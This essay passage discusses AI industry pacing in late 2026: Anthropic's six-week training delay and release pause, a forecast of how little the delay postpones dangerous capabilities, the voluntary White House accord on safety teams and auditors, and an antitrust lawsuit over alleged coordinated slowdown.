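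In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, months after it had loosened the biology filter. A company can therefore become less cautious about answering harmless questions while becoming more cautious about releasing new models.

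Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and its decision doesn't bind its rivals. As in the race models, a developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage while most of the danger remains. The estimate covers the delay's effect on the world, but not how much ground Anthropic loses to competitors.

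### Caution by agreement

An agreement that covers all the main developers would avoid this problem. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

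Neither deadline had passed by early December, so the accord has no record of compliance yet. The dates are also in an awkward order, since the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Teams, audits and controls can expose a company that quietly makes its models less cautious. But they don't by themselves set how cautious a model has to be, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes the result can leave. The accord could help most with the rare failures that customers don't notice.

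A company that talks to its rivals about a more direct agreement, to slow down together, now risks being sued by its own customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit does not establish that such an agreement existed or that one would be unlawful.

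The companies disagree about how much this matters. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test results or methods, but companies that want to agree on a slower pace would need more certainty, because antitrust law most clearly exists to prevent companies from limiting output together.
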